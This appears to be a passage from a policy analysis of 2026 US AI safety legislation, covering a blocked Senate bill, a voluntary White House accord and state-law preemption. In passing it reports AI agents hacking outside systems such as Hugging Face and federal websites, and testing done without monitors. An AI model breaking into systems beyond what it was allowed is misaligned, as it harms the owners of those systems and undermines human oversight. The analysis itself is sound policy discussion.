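By September, AI executives were warning about rogue agents and voters were growing anxious. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* attributes the push for stronger rules to both. Kim spoke on the floor about the incidents companies had disclosed and said the bill could be part of an approach "that will help us maintain control".

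The change to incident reporting follows most directly from the summer's events. OpenAI and Anthropic did eventually publish what had happened, but they chose when to publish and how much to disclose. A legal deadline would take away their choice of when. However, a company that fears punishment may search its own records less thoroughly, and Anthropic found its break-ins only because it went looking. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping the July bill's confidential channel for near misses and applying the deadlines only to serious incidents.

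Moving model examinations from the NSA to the Commerce Department is also likely to change what examiners look for. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and foreign spies. A civilian board could more naturally cover the full range of dangers, including models that deceive people or ignore their instructions, but it would have to find staff with the skills to test for them. The board would also both write the standards and examine the models, two jobs that the July bill kept separate.

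### Could the board stop a release?

Roll Call describes a duty to give the board access, but not a duty to wait for its approval. S. 5061 clearly requires no approval, and King & Spalding called it a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The September bill goes further because its standards would be enforceable, but how much further depends on how the board could enforce them.

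American law has precedents for both approaches. A drug company must wait for the government to approve a new medicine before selling it. A carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards, and the government can act later if they don't. If the bill worked like the car rules, the board would have no formal veto, but it would still have influence, because a company that released a model after learning it had failed a standard would be taking a serious legal risk.

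The size of that risk would depend on the penalty, which Roll Call does not report. One of the largest AI companies could treat a penalty of $100,000 a day as a cost of doing business, but not a court order to withdraw the model.

Other proposals are more explicit. The House's Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that other senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models.

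Unfinished tests raise the same difficulty. Under S. 5061, a company could release its model after 21 days whether or not the NSA had finished testing it. King & Spalding noted that the bill has no rule for that case, or for settling disagreements between a company and its testers over the results. If the September bill also sets only a deadline for access, the company in the example could release its model on 1 March while the board was still testing it. Requiring every release to wait for completed tests would let a slow or understaffed board hold up a model indefinitely. Congress could avoid both outcomes by letting the board extend the period once, for a fixed time and with written reasons.

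### Models that never leave the company

The 45-day period counts back from a model's release, so it would never begin for a model with no release date. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in. S. 5061 has the same limit. Its 21-day period counts back from when a provider introduces a model "into interstate or foreign commerce", which would cover sales to customers but is hard to apply to a company's internal use of a model.

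This is a large gap if the aim is to prevent incidents like the one that had just happened. Companies often run their most capable models internally before anyone outside can use them, and some of the Anthropic cases disclosed in October came from its staff's everyday work. In the ARI letter, advocacy groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

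The bill's other duties might apply whether or not a model is released. Roll Call describes the standards and incident reports as duties on developers, without tying them to a release. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in even though the model was unreleased, and the board could have set rules for how the company tested it. Government testers would still have had no right to see the model beforehand.

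### Secrets and state laws

A company that gives the government access to an unreleased model is sharing some of its most valuable property. If the board received the weights, as the NSA would under S. 5061, anyone who stole them from a government computer could run the model without its safeguards. Access through the company's own systems would lower that risk but would let the company see, and perhaps limit, what the testers did. Roll Call does not report which kind of access the bill would require.

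The July bill has several protections for confidential information. Its board could meet in private to discuss classified or proprietary matters, and outside researchers who used the test-bed would face limits on what they could publish. Incident reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and a company that filed one would keep its trade secret protection. The September bill would need stronger safeguards because its board would get access to the models themselves. If that board also had members from the AI industry, a company might have to show its next product to someone paid by a competitor, and barring that person from voting would not prevent this.

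The bill seems to leave state AI laws standing. Roll Call mentions no preemption clause, and when Cruz blocked the bill, he complained that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". The draft that Stan described would override those laws. The advocacy groups had asked Congress to set a minimum and let the states go beyond it, and Schatz had spent much of the past year defending the states' right to act. If state laws survived, the company with a model due out on 1 March would have to satisfy both the board and any state with its own rules.

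## Why did the Senate block the bill?

Ted Cruz blocked the AI Risk Management and Security Act by objecting to it. The Senate never held a vote, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported it. Cruz was negotiating a different AI safety bill at the time, and that bill helps explain which of his objections mattered most.

### Why make a request that would probably fail?

Warner and Schatz introduced their bill on 24 September. The same day, Warner told Virginia reporters that he would ask for unanimous consent but that it "probably won't happen", Belmore reported. He needed every senator to agree, or at least not object, to a bill that most had hardly had time to read.

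The sponsors had few other options because Republicans John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader, and Cruz, the committee chair, controlled the usual ways to advance a bill. A senator can request unanimous consent without help from either man, and even if the request fails, an opponent has to object in public.

This procedure leaves little room for bargaining. A senator who likes most of a bill but dislikes one part has to object to all of it, unless the sponsors agree to change it on the spot. It is therefore hard to tell from an objection how far apart the two sides are. Even a narrower bill from the majority party can fail this way. Two weeks earlier, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had blocked fellow Republican John Kennedy's bill requiring an AI "kill switch", according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

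### The exchange on the floor

Warner made his request on 29 September. The weekend before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had reached the websites of three US federal agencies. On Monday it dropped the release of its newest model because of safety concerns, according to The Standard's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*.

Warner said no member of either party he had spoken to thought Congress could stand still. Schatz made his argument about shareholders, and Kim credited some companies for the steps they had taken since the summer's incidents.

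Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was working with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risk. But he objected to this one, and Roll Call reported his reasons.

### Too much power for the Commerce Department

Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the AI Safety Board and the Commerce Department. Senators would indeed have been voting for standards that the board had not yet written.

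The bill Cruz was negotiating would also give the department a great deal of power, which weakens this objection. Under terms Reuters reported in mid-September, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. The government might also be able to block the release of a model, a power that does not appear in Roll Call's account of Warner's bill. The negotiators had not settled how far these powers would go, and Cruz may not have favoured all of them, but he was evidently willing to consider a strong role for the government.

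In Roll Call's account, none of the sponsors answered him directly on this point. Schatz's argument about shareholders comes closest to a reply, since without a strong board the companies would decide for themselves how careful to be.

### A role for judges

Cruz wanted "independent judges" to have a role. His own negotiations suggest he meant that a company could go to federal court if the government blocked its model.

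Companies could probably sue under Warner's bill too, because American law already lets courts review most final decisions by federal agencies. But it matters more whether a company can release its model while the court is deciding. If the government needed a judge's approval to block a release, a company might release the model before the judge ruled. If the block took effect immediately, the company could lose months of sales even if it won the case. Judges would also have to weigh technical evidence about a secret product quickly. A court could protect companies from an arbitrary or politically motivated decision, but it would be slower than a board of specialists and would know less about AI.

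The sponsors could have accepted some form of appeal to a special panel of judges without giving up much, because it would have left in place the standards, testing and incident reports their bill relies on.

### A bill from one party

Cruz also said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner" and that a good bill needed both parties. All three sponsors were Democrats, and the bill was five days old. Warner's remark about his colleagues was only a partial answer, because senators who agree Congress should act may still disagree about what it should do.

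The sponsors could have looked for a Republican partner. Josh Hawley of Missouri argued on national security grounds in *The Washington Post* that same day that the government should require testing of frontier models before release. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, already had a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Hawley's support would not have removed Cruz's objection, but it would have made it harder for Cruz to call the bill the work of one party.

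Cruz had also shown that he was willing to work with Schatz to regulate AI companies. The two wrote the CHATBOT Act, which would require AI companies to offer family accounts so that parents can control how their children use chatbots. The Commerce Committee approved it unanimously, according to EIN Presswire's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

Cruz objected to bills from both parties. The day after he stopped Warner's bill, he blocked one by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He and Blackburn had long fought over AI regulation.

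His complaint about closed lawmaking is harder to accept, because Warner's bill was public. He, Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating in private and had still not published any text by mid-September, Stan reported.

Cruz's last argument was that the United States is in an economic and ideological race with China. Thune, his partner in the talks, had told reporters two weeks earlier that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting America's position in that race. Cruz's own negotiations made sense only if he agreed.

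### The rival draft

The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft centred on a *duty of care*, a general legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Under accident law, for example, a shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor may have to pay a customer who slips, even if no law specifies how often to mop. Courts decide what is reasonable by looking at earlier cases and at what other careful shopkeepers do.

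Frontier AI has few earlier cases, and its customs are only a few years old. Reuters could not find out what the negotiators would count as reasonable. After the agents broke into Hugging Face, a duty of care alone might have left OpenAI and the government arguing about whether it was reasonable to test them without monitors. A standard from Warner's board could have settled the question beforehand. But a duty of care would also cover mistakes that nobody had thought to write a standard about. One law could combine the two approaches.

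The draft also seems to have left the government more discretion over when to step in. Reuters described powers that the commerce secretary could use, whereas Warner's bill would give the board access to every new frontier model. A secretary who saw no reason for concern, or who did not want to annoy the industry, might never send the auditors. Klobuchar wanted something firmer, saying any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to test their models. Stan said the main fight was over who would run the tests.

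Cruz said on X that the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would not have covered any of the summer's incidents, which involved hacking.

### Why the talks stalled

On 10 September, Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go, and that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, had made her concerns public.

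Cantwell was not one of the negotiators, but her opposition mattered because Cruz wanted the bill to go through their committee with support from both parties. She opposed light-touch regulation and would accept a federal law that overrode state laws only if it was strong. On 15 September Thune said he did not know whether the bill would get "any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, said he did not expect a vote because the Senate had little time left and much other business.

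President Trump made agreement even harder by calling the concerns about AI a "hoax" and suggesting that he would not sign new rules for the industry. Republican senators who backed the draft would have been defying him a few weeks before an election, for a bill he might veto.

By the morning of 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that the earliest chance for a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, was now the lame-duck session. Later that day he told the Senate that his work on the other bill was continuing, which was true, but he had no bill to offer in place of Warner's.

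### The fight over state laws

Cruz's complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws goes back to his failed 2025 push for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Republicans wanted to include the moratorium in Trump's tax and spending bill. Blackburn tried to negotiate a compromise with Cruz, then gave up and moved to strike the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

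That vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium once it was clear he would lose. The result showed that senators would not bar states from regulating AI for ten years without setting federal safety rules to replace state ones, but some of the 99 may still have supported other kinds of preemption.

Trump then tried to do part of the job himself with an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 4216* (2026), the order was titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", and Schatz's bill to cancel it went to the Commerce Committee. Kim co-sponsored that bill, so two of the three senators behind the September bill had already publicly opposed the order. Another co-sponsor, Chris Murphy of Connecticut, accused Trump of caring only about the profits of his rich friends in the industry, in a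 statement from the Office of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*.

States kept setting AI policy after the order. In September 2026, Maryland's governor announced a framework covering advanced AI systems, and Oregon's governor ordered safeguards for the AI her state buys, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

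Companies have a reasonable complaint about conflicting laws. At a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said that some laws require websites to check their users' ages while also restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He added that small companies suffer most from such conflicts.

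But his example comes from online safety. State safety rules for frontier AI developers are less likely to conflict. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within 30, a company can satisfy both by reporting within 15. Fifty slightly different sets of paperwork would still be a nuisance, and two states could in theory require incompatible tests. But for frontier models, the patchwork is mainly a problem of cost. Frontier developers are mostly large companies, and the largest can afford it.

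On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, suggested a compromise in which the federal government would handle catastrophic risks, which cross state lines, and the states would keep their authority over issues such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. The Senate negotiators seem to have been heading in a similar direction, since their draft would have blocked state laws only on certain risks. A House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would instead override state laws on AI development for three years. Fiefia objected to a provision of that length, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

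The disagreement is not strictly along party lines. Hawley and Blackburn, both Republicans, have fought the technology industry, while some Democrats are open to a national standard. Ted Lieu, who co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, does not oppose state laws but wants a consistent federal framework. By June, even OpenAI had changed its approach and was urging Congress to build on existing state laws, including a fairly strong one in Illinois, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

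Senators disagree most about what each side should give up in a deal. Most Democrats want strong federal standards and most Republican leaders want to override state laws, so a compromise would give each side some of what it wants. Warner's bill seems to have offered the standards without overriding state laws. If Cruz had let it through, Democrats would have had much less reason to agree to override those laws later, so he had a good reason to object even if he liked much of the bill.

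Democrats had the opposite worry, that strong state laws would be given up for weaker federal ones. Advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to warn against this, and the signatories of ARI's letter included the conservative Institute for Family Studies. State laws already protect people, while an undefined federal duty of care might require very little.

### Would more time have helped?

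The election calendar ruled out a new law that autumn, even if Cruz had not objected. If the Senate had passed the bill on 29 September, it would have had to wait until early November for the House to return from recess. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, thought the companies could regulate themselves. The bill would also have needed the signature of the president, who opposed new rules and announced his voluntary accord with the companies on 29 September. By objecting, Cruz denied the sponsors a victory in the Senate that would have put pressure on the House, but he probably did not prevent a law.

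Lack of time is a weaker explanation for why the talks failed. Cruz had scheduled a markup before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The negotiators then had most of September, with the summer's break-ins in the news, and still could not agree on who would test the models or how far the law should go. More time might have produced a compromise, but the negotiators disagreed about substance.

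The midterms also gave some Democrats a reason to wait. Semafor reported in June that many preferred to legislate afterwards, when they might have more control over the result. Warner, Schatz and Kim asked for action sooner. It is hard to tell how much they gave up by doing so, since Warner expected to fail and a failed request did not commit their party to anything. But he had been working on an AI safety bill since at least July, before the subject was popular, and on 1 October he promised to keep pushing this one (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

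The bill was brought up under unanimous consent, so one senator's objection was enough to block it. An ordinary vote would have been a better test of its support, but the bill would have needed 60 votes to reach one, including at least a dozen Republicans. Hawley might have been one of them. Thune could have scheduled a vote to find out who the others were, but he was backing the other bill.

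## Why not leave safety to the companies?

On the day Cruz blocked the bill, leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page safety pledge with President Trump at the White House. "They understand that they have to self-police," Trump told reporters, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). So Schatz was attacking government policy when he argued that the companies should not regulate themselves.

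### The case for self-regulation

Trump relies mostly on existing law. The day before the signing, he told *Time* magazine, "I have a guardrail," meaning the Justice Department and the FBI, according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). He warned that regulation could put American firms out of business. Two weeks earlier, he had written that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026).

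Criminal law is a reasonable way to deal with people who use AI to commit crimes, but it is poorly suited to the summer's break-ins. American hacking law mostly punishes people who enter a computer knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had told the agents to attack those particular organisations. The FBI could investigate, but prosecutors would struggle to find a person to charge.

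David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, made a more careful argument. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had just called for slower development. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes, Sacks told them to go ahead, since their companies led the field and needed nobody's permission. He also thought caution was good business, because a company whose model enabled a serious cyberattack could face huge product-liability claims, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.

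The companies also know their own systems best. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, told NPR that many of their employees are worried because they work with models the public has not seen. In July, Anthropic needed only a week of searching its own records to find break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed, and no regulator had the transcripts.

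But knowledge helps only if a company acts on it. One team at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in late May, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the White House signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The companies' understanding also has limits. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, told AP in December that it was getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

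Flexibility is a stronger argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that companies can revise a voluntary standard as their models change and pick an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It adds that an audit may catch a flaw before it does harm, and that the findings could later help a court tell recklessness from an accident. Federal agencies often need more than a year to write a rule. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that only weeks now separate one generation of models from the next. But unlike Cato, he called the companies' pledge "no substitute for hard law".

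Schatz asked whether companies would voluntarily hold back when they could be raising the value of their share offerings. That same week, OpenAI voluntarily shelved a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the company would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu noted that OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it had not stopped raising money. It was also under intense scrutiny after the break-ins. Still, Schatz's argument about financial incentives does not account for a company that gives up a product launch.

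### What the companies promised

The White House accord is 308 words long. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of "controls and audits":

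- Each company should monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment of the controls.
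- An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and make sure the company acts on them.

These are sensible precautions. They apply during training, so they cover models that a company has not released. Here the accord goes further than the bill's 45-day access rule, which applies only to models due for release. A team responsible for checking the controls might also have noticed that OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

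The accord lets the companies decide how good their precautions must be. It does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", as the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Two companies could run very different checks and both call them robust. The companies also do not have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. None of the four promises requires the companies to report an incident to the government or to warn the owner of a hacked system.

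Each company also chooses its own auditor. Sacks himself has accused METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident, of being too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent. Whether or not he is right, somebody has to settle such disputes, and the accord doesn't say who. Publicly traded companies also choose and pay their auditors, but they follow accounting rules they did not write, and regulators inspect the auditors. California has moved in that direction with new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders, The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reported.

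### What happens if a company breaks its word?

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Richard Blumenthal replied at a Senate hearing the next day that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound", according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

Much of the pact's wording is also noncommittal. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* comes from a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The six signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The former official argues that any government lawyer would strike those two words because nobody could ever prove such a statement false. According to the essay, the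 signatories use a firm "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards. But the essay gives too little weight to the signatories' statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

That line could have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and Mehta explained that a company may be deceiving the public if it announces a commitment and does not keep it. The threat is credible because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

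The FTC would have an easy case against a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor, but a much harder one against a company that called its weak controls "robust", because it would have to prove that they weren't. In a first deception case, the FTC can usually only order the company to stop, and can seek fines only if the company then violates the order.

Blumenthal's objection also holds against the FTC argument. The commission can punish a company for pretending to keep a promise, but a company that openly withdrew from the accord would not be deceiving anyone, and one that never signed would have made no promise under it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing. Microsoft had published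 its own code of conduct two weeks earlier. Cato, which likes the accord, concedes that it has no clear answer for a new frontier company that ignores the accord.

Cato also worries that enforcement could be arbitrary. Nobody has said which agency would decide whether a company's controls are good enough, or whether a clean audit would protect the company from legal action. An administration could be lenient with a company it likes and harsh with one it dislikes, even if both had done the same thing.

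### The December deadlines

On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord after officials met representatives of all six companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

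The dates make the accord easier to check. From 1 January, a reporter or senator can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a public deadline. If a company gives a false answer, the FTC would also have a better case than it had under the original wording.

They do not make it binding, however. The companies still write the standards, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date. The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditors may also have to wait a month before they can audit anything, because the minimum standards are not due until the end of January.

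### Government reviews before release

The administration has a separate arrangement for government testing under Executive Order 14409. Trump's advisers had considered a version that gave the government 90 days with a new model. After lobbying by Sacks and the industry, the final order allowed "up to" 30 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

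According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the system with help from other departments. They were to create a classified test of how well a model can hack and set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer could then volunteer a model for assessment. If the model qualified, the government could examine it for up to 30 days before the developer released it to "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer would choose together. The order expressly rules out turning this system into mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

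The test itself is kept secret for a good reason, since companies could otherwise train their models to pass it. But secrecy makes it hard for a company to predict how the government will treat its model. On 4 August the White House met large AI companies to clear up confusion about the rules. The framework stayed private, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

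Five Democratic senators had complained about secrecy in a letter the day before: Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Chris Coons of Delaware, Mark Kelly of Arizona and Adam Schiff of California. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Warner's office, includes the full letter, which describes how the government had treated Anthropic in June.

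On 12 June, before the new review system existed, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department cited an undisclosed security concern. The senators wrote that later accounts described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. It then negotiated privately with the department for 18 days before the restrictions ended.

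The senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns. They wanted to know what standards it applied, which laws it relied on, who made the decisions and how a company could challenge them. They also warned that unpredictable shutdowns could drive customers to Chinese models. Hugging Face had already used a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in, after American models refused to help.

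The June episode undercuts Trump's claim that the industry polices itself. His administration took two of the world's most advanced models off the market under rules that nobody outside the government could read. So companies already face a form of regulation, and a public law would at least let them know what is required. But the episode also partly supports Cruz's view that the bill would give the Commerce Department too much power. An AI Safety Board with published standards and a right of appeal would improve on what happened in June, unless it could change its demands without explanation.

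### Have companies kept earlier promises?

The accord followed voluntary commitments that leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made to President Joe Biden's White House in July 2023. They promised to test the security of their systems, work toward sharing information and develop ways to detect AI-made content. Other companies joined later, bringing the total to 16.

A year on, *MIT Technology Review* found that companies had made progress on several promises, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting against cyberattacks and insiders, and marking AI-made content. It found that they still needed to do more to report publicly what their models could do and to give outsiders ways to report problems, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The results suggest that companies are quickest to keep promises that also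 serve their own interests, since better security protects their secrets and public reporting can embarrass them.

It is also hard to know how much the pledge accomplished, because companies might have taken some of these steps anyway. In late 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would stand by the pledge, and only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. They may have kept their commitments, but a customer relying on the 2023 promises could not have been sure that they still applied.

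The record on government testing was uneven too. In 2023 several companies pledged to give Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, access to their models. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any beforehand, according to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024). Voluntary access has improved since, though OpenAI had been free to delay it. The institute's tests in the summer of 2026 included models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the public learned a good deal from them.

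Such cases prompted ARI and 19 other organisations to write to Senate leaders on 16 September. The organisations gave the companies credit for their voluntary transparency agreements, but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies are following their own safety commitments.

The letter went too far in claiming that experience had proved "time and again" that technology companies cannot set their own safety rules, because the evidence on the 2023 promises is more mixed. The letter's complaint about verification is much stronger. The accord, signed 13 days later, does little to address it, since the public may never learn what the auditors find, even if all six companies hire excellent ones.

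### Why would a company ask for rules?

Some of the companies have asked for regulation themselves. In June OpenAI called for a binding national safety framework that would require testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In September Amodei argued that the best way to slow development was to regulate every frontier company in the United States, with outside audits and permanent evaluators inside each one. Altman agreed, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

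Sacks asked why the companies did not just slow down. An example with invented numbers shows why that is difficult. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend two more months testing a model. Every release that skips the testing costs each company $1 billion, because an accident at one would scare customers away from both. But a company that releases while the other is still testing takes $3 billion of business from it.

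If both companies test, neither loses anything. If only one skips the tests, it gains $2 billion and the other loses $4 billion. If both skip them, each loses $2 billion. Each company is therefore better off skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had tested. A law requiring both to test would save each company $2 billion, so even a company that cared only about its own profit could want one.

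Sacks would reply that Anthropic and OpenAI have a large lead and could agree to slow down together. But competitors who agree to hold back their products invite antitrust suits. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Sacks himself accused them of wanting to form a cartel. A legal requirement would let them slow down without making a deal with each other. It would not bind Chinese companies, though, and Altman said the industry would need the government's help with international coordination.

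Companies may also want rules that hold back their competitors. Ferguson has warned that they could use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that act as a "moat". A company worth a trillion dollars can afford a department to deal with auditors and government testers, but a small rival may not be able to. Lawmakers should therefore be wary when large companies offer to write the details of the rules.

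The accord has the same problem. Six of the largest companies in the field have agreed to meet regularly and set standards, but smaller companies are not included in those meetings, as Cato pointed out. Smaller companies would have more say in a federal board's rules, because agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it.

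## Should Congress legislate before a disaster or wait?

The White House accord left room for a law later. Its text said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", Roll Call reported. So even the signatories accepted that Congress might one day write AI safety rules. Schatz wanted them now, and his argument, as Grube reported it, rests on three premises:

- A grave AI accident could happen soon.
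- Safety rules would make one less likely.
- If Congress waits, it will probably end up writing the rules after people have been hurt.

The summer's break-ins make a serious accident plausible, though we can't tell from them how likely one is. Rules would not have to be very good to help. Warner gave a modest example in November, in Virginia radio station WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026). He blamed outages at Apple, JP Morgan Chase and the National Security Agency on teams rushing to patch the hundreds of security flaws that AI was now finding. With rules in place, he said, "we would have warned people". People could then have prepared for the outages, even though a warning would not have prevented them.

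The premise about waiting is a claim about Congress. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said in AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). Congress moved quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, but only after the harm had begun. It has moved more slowly on AI. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, and little came of it.

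Warner made the same point about national security in a July speech, which his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). He said the worst failures often come when the government recognises a threat but acts only after a crisis. He also said Congress had waited too long on social media. That example is worse than he made it sound, because a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled, according to AP, and still hasn't become law years after the problems became obvious.

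Still, if Congress studied AI for another year, it might pass a law before a disaster happened. Schatz's argument also depends on a one-year delay turning into several.

Warner also considered how the public would react. He told WVTF that many people believed a cyberattack had hit commercial refrigerators in France, spoiling millions of dollars' worth of food. If that happened at every Kroger or Safeway in Virginia, he said, "people would be revolting". His remark suggests, although he did not say so, that a disaster could cause a backlash that stops useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Germany had a similar reaction to nuclear power. It shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, though no German reactor had failed. Someone who doubts the catastrophe warnings but wants AI to cure diseases therefore has a reason to support safety rules too.

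### The case for waiting

Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill in September, saying Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, according to A News. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the proposal because he thought another study could mean more delay.

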